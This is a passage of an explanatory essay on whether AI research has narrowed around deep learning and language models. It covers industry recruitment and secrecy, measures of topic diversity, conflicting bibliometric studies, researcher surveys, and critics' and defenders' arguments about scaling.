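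Conference papers help people get these jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar review scores, backgrounds and careers. Acceptance increased the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. It was also mainly limited to men, as acceptance instead made female students more likely to get a tenure-track university post. Some of these careers must have depended on luck, because conference reviewers are so inconsistent.

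The job market also rewards some subjects more than others. Among people who published in computer science, each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of a job at one of the six companies, an increase of about 7% relative to the average chance. AI papers were a weaker predictor of university jobs than papers in other areas of computer science. A student who wants a company job therefore has a reason to choose AI over databases, but these results don't show that companies prefer one approach within AI.

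*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that deep learning researchers were more likely than others to move to companies, as were researchers whose work had more citations. By themselves, these moves should reduce the share of university researchers who work on deep learning. But students can see where the well-paid jobs are, so the moves probably lead more students to take up deep learning than the number of researchers they remove from universities.

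Companies tend to recruit young, successful researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* gives a 2025 estimate that researchers about five years into their careers, with some of the most cited work, were 100 times more likely to move to a company in the following year than those ten years in with average citations. Universities are therefore losing many of the people who might have led a new approach.

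### What researchers do after they move

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to companies with academics of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. After three years, those at companies were writing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining more than six times as many patents. Comparing them with other movers is fairer than with people who stayed, because anyone who changes jobs may be unusually ambitious or unhappy. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before they moved.

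Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop of 57% after five years, but the researchers who joined big companies had been publishing increasingly often before they moved. If those researchers were working harder to attract an offer, their output would have fallen somewhat anyway. The team estimates that without big companies' recruitment, about 1,050 more AI papers and nearly 2,000 more papers in other areas of computer science would be published each year. The loss of AI papers is small in a field where a single conference accepts several thousand a year. The effect on other subjects could be more important, because after moving, researchers produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers on anything else.

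It is harder to tell whether their work becomes less original. Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that movers gained citations at first, but the gain faded. Their later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), reports that novelty and impact tended to fall after a move. The move itself may not explain all of this decline. Citations depend partly on luck, and companies recruit people whose recent papers have done unusually well, so their next papers would probably do worse wherever they worked.

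To try to correct for this, the 2021 study matched movers with similar researchers who stayed in universities. But matching can't account for plans that don't show up in a publication record, such as a decision to stop exploring and build products. Published papers are also a biased sample of what people do at companies. If a company keeps its most original work secret, its researchers will look less original than they are.

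### The case for company money

Supporters of company research can reply that companies funded deep learning because it worked, and that they took risks universities could not. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI spent millions on GPT-3 when it was far from obvious that more scaling would produce such a versatile model. A university department could not have paid for a project this uncertain, and a grant panel probably would have turned it down.

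Publication records offer some support. Färber and Tampakis describe a study of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 that found company papers were about as good as academic ones. Another study, of 10,000 papers from 2015 to 2019, found that academics mentioned fashionable topics roughly two years later than companies did, so companies weren't just copying academic trends. However, being early is weaker evidence of good judgement when a company is large enough to start a trend itself, and we hear much less about the expensive projects that failed.

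The reply is strongest for the years around 2012, when companies backed methods that many academics doubted. IBM had done the same for speech recognition in the 1970s. In both cases company money made AI research more varied, because the companies wanted something different from what most researchers were working on. That is less true today, when the biggest AI companies sell similar products and compete for the same customers. If another approach would take ten years to become useful, each company has good reason to let someone else pay for it, as in Acemoglu's model.

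### What companies no longer publish

In the mid-2010s, technology companies let the academics they hired continue to publish, partly because researchers wanted to. Richard Socher, who runs the search company You.com, recalled that all the big laboratories were publishing all the time then. According to The Logic, companies began to reconsider letting researchers publish after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

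Secrecy restricts what other researchers can study. They need to know what data a model was trained on to find out how it affects the model's behaviour, and they need the model's weights to study what happens inside it. If a company offers a model only as a paid service, outsiders can test its answers but not examine its internals, and the company may replace the model before they finish. They can use models whose weights are public, but those may behave differently from the models most people use. Patents make up for some of the papers that companies don't publish, since they describe inventions publicly, but they also restrict who may use the inventions.

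Companies also influence research by doing well on benchmarks. From 2020, companies or their academic partners led a group of major benchmarks 91% of the time, up from 62% before 2017. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI, told MIT Sloan that if industry's benchmarks win, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow its lead than to think differently.

Unpublished failed experiments may be the most serious loss. A company that spends millions testing an alternative to the transformer and then drops it has learned something valuable. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can see only that it kept using transformers. They don't know whether the alternative failed badly, fell just short or never got a proper trial. Information cascades form when people can see others' choices but not the evidence behind them.

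Outsiders can try the finished models and see that they work, which should stop them from copying a plainly bad method. But they can't tell from this whether another method would have done better with the same money, and the people most likely to know have often stopped publishing.

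## Has AI research become narrower?

AI research has probably become somewhat narrower since the 2010s. A much larger share of conference papers are about large language models than before 2023, and several studies find that work has concentrated on fewer topics. These studies differ on when this began, and another finds no narrowing. The results differ largely because the studies choose papers and define topics differently. None measures the variety of methods separately from the variety of problems, so they could easily miss a narrowing of methods, which is the change that critics of deep learning worry about most.

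### Measuring diversity

To measure a field's diversity, researchers first sort its papers into topics. They often use a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers, such as "scan", "lesion" and "tumour". Each group is a topic. The software estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic, so a paper might be 60% medical imaging and 40% neural networks. Averaging these percentages across all papers gives each topic's share of the field, p.

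Diversity depends on how many topics there are, how evenly papers are spread among them and how different the topics are. The simplest measure is concentration, Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. If every paper has exactly one topic, this is the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic. Shannon entropy, −Σpᵢ log₂ pᵢ, rises as the field becomes more varied. It is 1 bit for two equally common topics, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight.

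Unlike those two measures, the Rao-Stirling index accounts for how different the topics are. It is the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers, calculated as Σdᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ summed over all pairs of different topics. Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a field has three topics: language models, image recognition and symbolic rule learning. The first two both use deep learning, so they are 0.2 apart, while symbolic rule learning is 0.8 from each of them. Language models have 40% of the papers and the other topics have 30% each. Concentration is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. The Rao-Stirling index is 2 × (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38. Each pair counts twice because either topic could come first.

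Language models then grow to 60% of the field, at the expense of one of the other topics.

| Shares of language models, image recognition and symbolic rules | Concentration | Entropy | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% (before) | 0.34 | 1.57 bits | 0.38 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (symbolic rules shrink) | 0.46 | 1.30 bits | 0.22 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% (image recognition shrinks) | 0.46 | 1.30 bits | 0.36 |

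The Rao-Stirling index falls by almost half if the field loses most of its symbolic research, but only slightly if people move from one deep learning topic to another. Concentration and entropy change by the same amount in both cases. The Rao-Stirling index is therefore the better measure for a debate about paradigms, provided that the distances it uses between topics are sensible. Researchers usually have to estimate these distances from how often two topics appear in the same paper.

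### AI papers up to 2020

The main historical baseline comes from Klinger and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2022. They downloaded 1.84 million arXiv preprints posted up to August 2020, identified those about AI by their vocabulary and sorted them into more than 550 topics. They then calculated the three measures above and a fourth, Weitzman's, which adds up the distances between topics but ignores how many papers each topic has. A field could therefore score well on Weitzman's measure with a handful of papers on each unusual topic and all the rest on the same one.

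Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017 on every measure except Weitzman's, which mostly rose earlier and more smoothly. The pattern was much the same when the team changed its definition of an AI paper, used a different topic model, or sampled 1,000 papers from each year. In some of these checks, diversity fell slightly towards the end.

AI research therefore seems to have become more varied while deep learning was becoming dominant. Klinger and colleagues link this increase to the use of deep learning in many new settings. Topics in computer vision, language, security and health became more prominent, while symbolic AI and older statistical methods became less so. The later stagnation is consistent with narrowing, but it is weak evidence by itself because a field can't keep diversifying forever.

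### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. They drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group, because a larger collection would contain more topics, and repeated this 30 times for each measure. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

Some of this gap reflects what companies sell. They wrote more about advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, while universities wrote more about medical scans, epidemics and law. Those differences would exist even if everyone used the same methods. But universities also did relatively more work on symbolic AI and on methods that imitate evolution or swarms, so companies seem to have been more committed to deep learning.

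The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team took 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each and estimated in 18 ways how diversity differed between companies and the rest, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. Companies came out as less diverse in 15 of the estimates, but 13 of the 18 had a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) below 2 in size, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published table marks all 18 as significant with a star, including one with a t-value of −0.15, so the stars are unreliable.

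The least diverse organisations seemed to include MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. All four universities were among the five that worked with companies most often, and 60% of company papers had a university co-author. A contrast between large, prestigious institutions and everyone else may therefore fit the data about as well as one between companies and universities.

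Company papers were also more influential, averaging about 26 citations against 14 for other papers. The medians were only 1 and 0, so the averages depend heavily on a small number of highly cited papers. Company papers still received roughly twice as many citations in a model that accounted for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. Klinger and colleagues suspect that this influence draws other researchers towards the companies' topics, but they did not test whether researchers who cite company papers later change what they work on.

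### Since ChatGPT

Their data stop more than two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the years since, counting keywords in 80,814 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the leading conferences on language (ACL) and computer vision (CVPR). Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year, under 4% of that year's total, had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, the count was 3,720, or 19%. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from almost no papers before 2021 to 11% in 2025.

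The number of papers on a topic can grow rapidly without research becoming more concentrated on it. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, increased almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025. But the conferences grew eightfold, so reinforcement learning's share of papers stayed at about 6%.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes. The change is clearest at ACL, where the five largest topics took a growing share of papers and traditional subjects, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, stagnated or declined. At NeurIPS, older subjects such as optimisation still had many papers, though their share fell. The study has no overall index of diversity, and its figures depend on how broadly one defines a topic. For example, the exact label "large language models" covers 7% of the 2025 papers, while all keywords containing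 "language model" cover 19%.

The study also advises researchers to choose a topic that appeared within the last three years, is growing at least 2.5-fold a year, has already reached several conferences and has clear founding papers. When Khanbayov and Kurban tested a similar rule on data up to 2022, it picked out 71 topics, of which 19 at least tripled by 2025, twice the success rate of choosing at random. The test measured future popularity, not scientific value, though a student might reasonably treat a topic's growth as a hint that it is promising. If many students used the rule, they would help make its predictions come true.

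In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics. By 2025, language-model topics such as reasoning and handling long texts each had more than 200 papers a year, while machine translation and graph-based networks had levelled off or declined. But 200 papers is only about 1% of the year's total. This study doesn't calculate a diversity index either. Its early figures are an unreliable baseline, because it has only 264 papers from 2020 for a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, while Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,898 at NeurIPS alone.

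Xue and colleagues found that papers presenting a new benchmark or dataset rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025, although the 2025 data were incomplete. Nearly all of the ten most common subjects for these papers involved large language models. Researchers usually have to show that new methods do well on benchmarks, so this could keep attention on language models for years. The new benchmarks could also expose the models' weaknesses sooner, as the speech contests of the 1980s did for rule-based programs.

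Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite in *Paper Espresso*, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They studied 13,388 papers that users of the AI-sharing site Hugging Face had recommended between May 2023 and April 2026. The entropy of the papers' topics stayed at around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, and new topics kept appearing.

This is weak evidence of broadening. A language model chose the topic labels freely, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as separate topics. If a topic with 20% of papers acquires a second name and authors use the two equally, entropy rises by 0.2 bits even though the research hasn't changed. The monthly number of papers also more than tripled at its peak, and larger samples include more rare topics, which raises entropy. Entropy could therefore stay steady even if research narrowed somewhat. After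 Du and colleagues merged similar labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers.

They did find that papers with unusual combinations of topics got about twice as many votes as papers with conventional ones, which is one sign that AI researchers value originality. Votes on a website matter much less to a career than acceptances or job offers, but this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply ignore unfamiliar work.

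### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about the years from 2012 to 2017. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured how concentrated the papers were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally common and approaches 1 when a single topic accounts for almost all papers. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose. They suggest that deep learning began to overshadow other topics at that point, whereas Klinger and colleagues find that diversity began to increase then.

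The findings probably differ more because of the choice of papers than the choice of measure. Only 6% of the AI preprints that Klinger and colleagues studied dated from 2012 or earlier. As more kinds of researcher began posting on arXiv, its AI papers would have become more varied even if the field had not. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using 41 conferences and 139 journals devoted to AI. The choice of measure probably matters less because the Gini coefficient and concentration both depend only on the topics' shares and usually move together. Zhou and colleagues also got similar results with 100 and 200 topics.

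However, their selection leaves out papers that apply AI in other subjects, many of which Klinger and colleagues included. Both studies could be right, because deep learning may have crowded out other topics at the main AI conferences while spreading into medicine, physics and elsewhere.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared papers by how often they used scientific terms, without sorting them into topics. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and measured the distance between random pairs, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share none. In computer science the average distance fell by 0.016 between 2015 and 2025, in almost a straight line, while mathematics and physics hardly changed. The fall slowed slightly after 2022, so researchers' use of language models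 to write can't be the main cause.

A drop of 0.016 is larger than it sounds, because two random papers share so few terms that the average distance is about 0.98. But that average covers all of computer science, so it could fall without AI research becoming narrower. Suppose two AI papers are 0.95 apart on average, any other pair of computer science papers is 0.99 apart on average, and neither average changes. If AI grows from 30% to 70% of computer science, the chance that a random pair are both AI papers rises from 9% to 49%, and the average distance across the field falls by 0.016. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI's growth alone might account for the whole drop.

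Some of the fall may also come from how people write papers. The phrase "neural information processing systems", the full name of NeurIPS, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms in computer science. It must appear mostly in reference lists, which nearly doubled in length. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about topics such as copyright and ethics approval from biomedical papers, much of the apparent loss of diversity disappeared. They made no similar correction for computer science. Removing every such phrase would go too far, because citing the same conference is still a sign that researchers read the same literature.

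| Study | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AI conferences and journals, 1990–2021 | More diverse until about 2012, then less |
| Klinger and colleagues | AI preprints up to 2020 | More diverse after 2012, level from about 2017 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science preprints, 2015–2025 | Steadily less diverse |
| Du and colleagues | Popular AI preprints, 2023–2026 | No clear change |

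Some narrowing is likely, because none of these studies finds a clear increase in diversity after 2017 and language models have become more prominent at the big conferences. The size of the narrowing is much less certain, because nobody has used one set of topics and one diversity index to measure the same AI conferences from before 2012 to the present.

### Scientists who use AI

A separate debate concerns scientists who use AI as a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, so their results don't measure AI research itself.

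Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range than the same number of other papers. Hao and colleagues measured this range by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then calculating how widely the points spread. AI use was most common in areas with plenty of data, and had almost no relationship with an area's earlier impact or its priority for funders. This suggests that scientists used AI where it worked, though the career benefits gave them a strong reason to look for such areas.

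The 4.6% gap is between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not between science before and after AI. Papers that share any one tool would probably be more alike than papers that use many different tools, so the gap doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. In *When AI Meets Science*, a study of 46 fields, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) also found that research using AI was concentrated in relatively few topics. However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use with more novel papers. These findings are compatible, because each paper could combine ideas in an unusual way while most of them used the same rich datasets.

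### Many topics, one method

A field can cover many topics and still depend on a single method. Suppose AI researchers publish equal numbers of papers on ten problems, each with its own method. Concentration is 0.1 whether we sort the papers by problem or by method. If researchers then switch to one method for all ten problems, concentration by problem stays at 0.1, but concentration by method rises to 1.

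According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the computer vision conference CVPR had no papers on large language models before 2020, but by 2025 models that combine language and images were among its leading topics. Papers on these models may increase the variety of topics in computer vision while making its methods more like those of language research.

Topic models detect only part of such a change, because they mix words for problems with words for methods. In Zhou and colleagues' results, for example, a topic called "multilayer perceptron" declines while one for deep neural networks rises, although the second method grew out of the first. A proper test would label each paper's problem and method separately. Xue and colleagues may have most of the data for this test, because they already used a language model to record the methods and network designs in each paper they studied.

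Paper counts also miss unpublished work. Klinger and colleagues expected that companies' unpublished research would be mostly applied, and that including it would have made AI look even narrower. That was reasonable in 2020, when the big laboratories published much of their basic research. Now that they publish less, the missing work could include experiments with quite different methods, which would make the field look broader, or thousands of small improvements to the transformer, which would make it look narrower. We can't determine from paper counts which is more common.

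Even a perfect measure of diversity would not show whether a field was too narrow. Machine translation has shrunk as a separate topic at ACL partly because general language models can translate, and few people would want to reverse that for the sake of variety. In the earlier example of a hundred researchers, the harm done by the 92–8 split between approaches A and B depends on whether A deserves its reputation, but the concentration is 0.85 either way.

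## Do AI researchers believe in the dominant approach, and were the doubters right?

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, even as the field concentrated on it. In surveys from 2022 and 2025, about three-quarters or more of those who gave an opinion expressed some doubt. These answers are weaker evidence of herding than they look, because someone can doubt that an approach will reach its most ambitious goal and still think it is the best one to work on. Many doubters also underestimated deep learning. By late 2026, AI had progressed faster than most experts expected, though much of that progress came from better methods rather than scaling alone.

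### The AAAI survey

In 2024 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, brought together 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of AI research. Their report covers 17 topics and includes a survey of the AAAI community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in universities and 19% from company researchers (AAAI, 2025). In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can.

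Journalists turned this result into several different claims. TechSpot described it as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models. Gizmodo ran the stronger headline *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority of members did not think neural networks alone would be enough. A researcher who expects neural networks to reach human level with a better training method would accept TechSpot's version and reject Scientific American's. The phrase "current approaches" is vague, so the respondents probably didn't all interpret it the same way either.

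The number of people behind the 76% is also unclear, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the gap between AI's image and reality, and 31% chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. If 36% of respondents chose the AGI topic, the doubters would number about 130, rather than 361 (76% of all 475 respondents). AAAI acknowledges that people with strong opinions on a topic are more likely to choose it. Many deep learning researchers have also long preferred NeurIPS to AAAI's meetings, so AAAI's members may be more sceptical of deep learning than the field as a whole.

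Some respondents thought that symbolic methods were missing. When asked how much of a system would have to be symbolic for it to reason as well as a person, 61.8% said at least half. That includes the 37% who chose the middle answer of about half, who may only have meant that both kinds of method would be needed, since there is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is. Only 23.7% thought that a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so the respondents were not all defenders of formal logic, and 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important.

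In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) urged it to act on views like these by funding many different approaches, and pointed out that neural networks were once underappreciated. That one comeback is limited support for the proposal, since most neglected approaches have stayed neglected.

### Doubting the goal but choosing the approach

The student at the beginning could easily be one of the 76%. She might think that language-model agents will never lead to AGI but choose them because she expects them to be very useful in offices and laboratories. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of AAAI's respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Some of the 77% may still want AGI eventually, but most respondents were probably not judging their own work by how directly it led there.

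Doubting one approach also doesn't mean believing in another. Suppose a researcher thinks scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI, symbolic methods have a 5% chance, and otherwise it will take an idea that nobody has had yet. She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work. But scaling would still be the most promising approach available to her, and she would be following her own judgement if she chose it.

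Another kind of doubt is about how much of the field's effort an approach deserves. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to AAAI's project, criticised the "vast investments in scaling" because no comparable effort accompanied them. A researcher can object to this imbalance while working on the popular approach. In the earlier example of a hundred researchers, all 92 working on approach A could agree that A was better and that too many people were working on it.

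AAAI's respondents did suspect their field of herding. Among those who answered the questions in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 79% said the current perception of AI's abilities did not match reality, and 74% agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. However, the panel asked how the mismatch was hindering research, and so assumed that it was. Respondents were also judging other people's motives. A researcher who chose language models for good reasons may still believe that everyone else was following a fashion, and researchers are not especially good at guessing what their colleagues think.

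### What language researchers thought of each other

The best evidence on this is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. For each of about 32 controversial statements, respondents said whether they agreed, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues analysed the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who had done so.

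| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

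Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. It can sustain itself, because people who doubt an approach may keep quiet if they think they are in a minority, and their silence then makes other doubters feel outnumbered too. These doubters keep their own opinion but hide it, whereas people in an information cascade copy the crowd because they think it probably knows better.

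Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because she thinks reviewers won't value it. The figures in the table suggest how large her mistake could be. Suppose her paper would draw on linguistics, and that anyone who wants more use of neighbouring sciences would welcome it. If 82% of the field feels this way and three reviewers are chosen at random, the chance that at least two will be sympathetic is 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18, or 91%. If she believes that only 53% feel this way, she will put that chance at 54%. In practice, knowing the true percentage would help her less than this difference suggests, because a reviewer may favour such research in principle and still dislike the paper.

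Some of the gap between opinions and guesses may come from uncertainty. Respondents who don't know what their colleagues think may pick the middle band, and random picks will average 50%. Each of the five guesses in the table is closer to 50% than the true figure is. The 47% guess for scaling, which Michael and colleagues highlight as the largest error in the survey, is almost exactly what random guessing would give.

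Random guessing can't explain the answers about linguistics, though. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of the structure of language, such as diagrams of how a sentence's words relate, but they guessed that only between 31% and 38% of colleagues would agree. Random guesses would have averaged about 50%, so respondents were leaning towards the belief that their colleagues thought learning from data was enough. NLP researchers therefore seem to have overestimated their field's commitment to scaling, though probably by less than the headline figure suggests.

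The sample has weaknesses too. Academics made up 73% of respondents, Americans were overrepresented, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Views differed by employer, with 82% of academics saying private companies had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of company researchers. People who said the field focused too much on scale were more likely to object to companies' influence (correlation 0.43). Perhaps they saw scaling's faults more clearly from outside, or resented an approach they could not afford. Company researchers were less keen on neighbouring sciences, but their rate of agreement, 68%, was still higher than the average guess.

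These answers come closer than AAAI's to showing that researchers disliked where their field was going. But Michael and colleagues did not ask whether respondents worked on scaling themselves, and in 2022 few academics could train a very large model. Many of the critics may already have been working on something else, rather than crowding into an approach they doubted. A better survey would ask people what they work on, and what they would work on if every topic offered the same prospects for papers, funding and jobs.

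Michael and colleagues also ask why so few people did the interdisciplinary work that 82% of respondents wanted. They suggest that the respondents may have been thinking wishfully, because few researchers know how to get useful results from linguistics or cognitive science. If so, better incentives would not help much until somebody worked out how to get such results.

Language models' share of papers at leading AI conferences rose several-fold in the three years after the survey came out. If pluralistic ignorance had been a major reason for the focus on scale, the survey should have weakened that focus by showing doubters that others shared their doubts. But the rise isn't a fair test of this explanation, because ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey and gave researchers new reasons to work on language models, including better evidence that they were useful.

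### Why critics expect language models to fall short

Some of the best-known critics helped create modern AI. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field had spent 2020 to 2025 in an age of scaling and was returning to an age of research. He compared a language model to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them all, but is less impressive in a job than someone who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement. He also accused the field of herding, saying that scaling had left so little room for anything else that there were more AI companies than ideas. He thought companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Sutskever runs a company that is betting on new research, so he has an interest in this view, but he also knows from the inside how AI companies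 make these decisions.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had told Patel two months earlier that language models were a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals, acts, and learns from what happens. He doubted that imitating text was even a good starting point for this kind of learning.

Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", which predict how the physical world will change. He has often used a simple calculation to argue that language models are unreliable. If each fragment of text a model writes has a chance e of introducing an error, and the model can't recover from errors, an answer of n fragments has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being right. When e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 fragments has almost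 no chance.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that models can't recover from errors. If a model with the same error rate checked its work every 100 fragments and fixed 99% of its errors, it would have a 91% chance of getting through 10,000 fragments without a lasting error. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires far more than 10,000 fragments. LeCun's argument that text is a poor guide to the physical world has held up better, since a robot can't undo a physical mistake, such as dropping a cup, by editing its answer.

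AAAI's chapter on robots and other "embodied" AI makes a similar argument. People rarely write down everyday knowledge they assume everyone shares, so a model can't learn all of it from text. The chapter adds that watching videos would not be enough either, because a passive observer never finds out what its own actions would do.

François Chollet criticizes language models for shallow learning. The chapter *Future of AI* in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors. Language models tended to give this famous answer even to altered versions of the puzzle where it no longer made sense. Companies later patched the examples critics had found, but small changes to the wording brought the failures back. The chapter says that more than 25,000 people review such failures and write better answers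 full time, and compares the work to whack-a-mole. If this is right, rising scores partly reflect how many failures people have fixed by hand.

### The case that deep learning earned its place

Sutton also wrote the most influential defence of the idea behind scaling. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. The lesson was bitter because it made years of the researchers' careful work look like a distraction.

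Language was a hard test of this idea because linguists already knew so much about it. In a 2018 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton said that a system with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" worked much better than one that people had given such knowledge (quoted in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, Fortune, 2026). He then corrected himself, saying that the trained system does know a lot about language, but nobody put the knowledge there. In 2022, half of the NLP researchers in the metasurvey still expected explicit linguistic structure to be necessary for some important problems. Language models have since become fluent in many languages without such structure.

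Sutton can consistently defend general methods and criticise language models. He recommended learning and search, and he regards the human writing that language models learn from as one more form of human knowledge, which will eventually run out. Since 2024, companies have increasingly trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the models learn from success and failure as well as from text. This is partly what Sutton wanted, but the companies start with a language model, which he thought was the wrong place to start.

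The results in mathematics are the best evidence that this combination works. AI has found new proofs, including solutions to open problems. A model can't remember a proof that nobody has written, and people couldn't have patched these problems one at a time because they didn't know the answers. Chollet's examples of brittle answers may still describe how models sometimes fail, but they are no longer a good argument that deep learning can't produce original reasoning.

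Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to AI. A model can try a problem thousands of times while a computer checks each proof, and a single success gives it something to learn from. Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson covered why real-world tasks fit poorly into this kind of training, and why it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one. A company can't train a model on thousands of attempts at a task if each one takes years to judge.

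Supporters of symbolic AI can claim some of the credit. Programs that check formal proofs are symbolic, as are many of the calculators, databases and planning tools that AAAI lists as aids for language models. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the result uses a neural network and a symbolic system together. Whether that makes it "half symbolic", as many of AAAI's respondents expected, depends mostly on how the term is defined. But the neural network controls which tools are used and when, which is the reverse of what many advocates of symbolic AI had in mind.

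Defenders of alternatives sometimes overstate the historical evidence for them. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2025), David Jensen said that every advance in AI had come from people willing to "explore ideas that didn't fit the dominant paradigm". That was true of neural networks in the 1990s, but the transformer and models that reason at length before answering both came from researchers working within deep learning. The white paper by Jensen and colleagues drew on discussions with senior researchers honoured as AAAI Fellows, many of whom built their careers before 2012. They have seen one dominant approach fall, so they may be quicker than younger colleagues to expect the same of another.

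### Did events refute the doubters?

Some doubts about deep learning have held up poorly. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, said that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". Its expert panel expected researchers to combine deep learning with more specialised, hand-built methods. The panel also noted that deep learning itself used different designs for different tasks, such as transformers for language and convolutional networks for images. Transformers have since become common in computer vision too.

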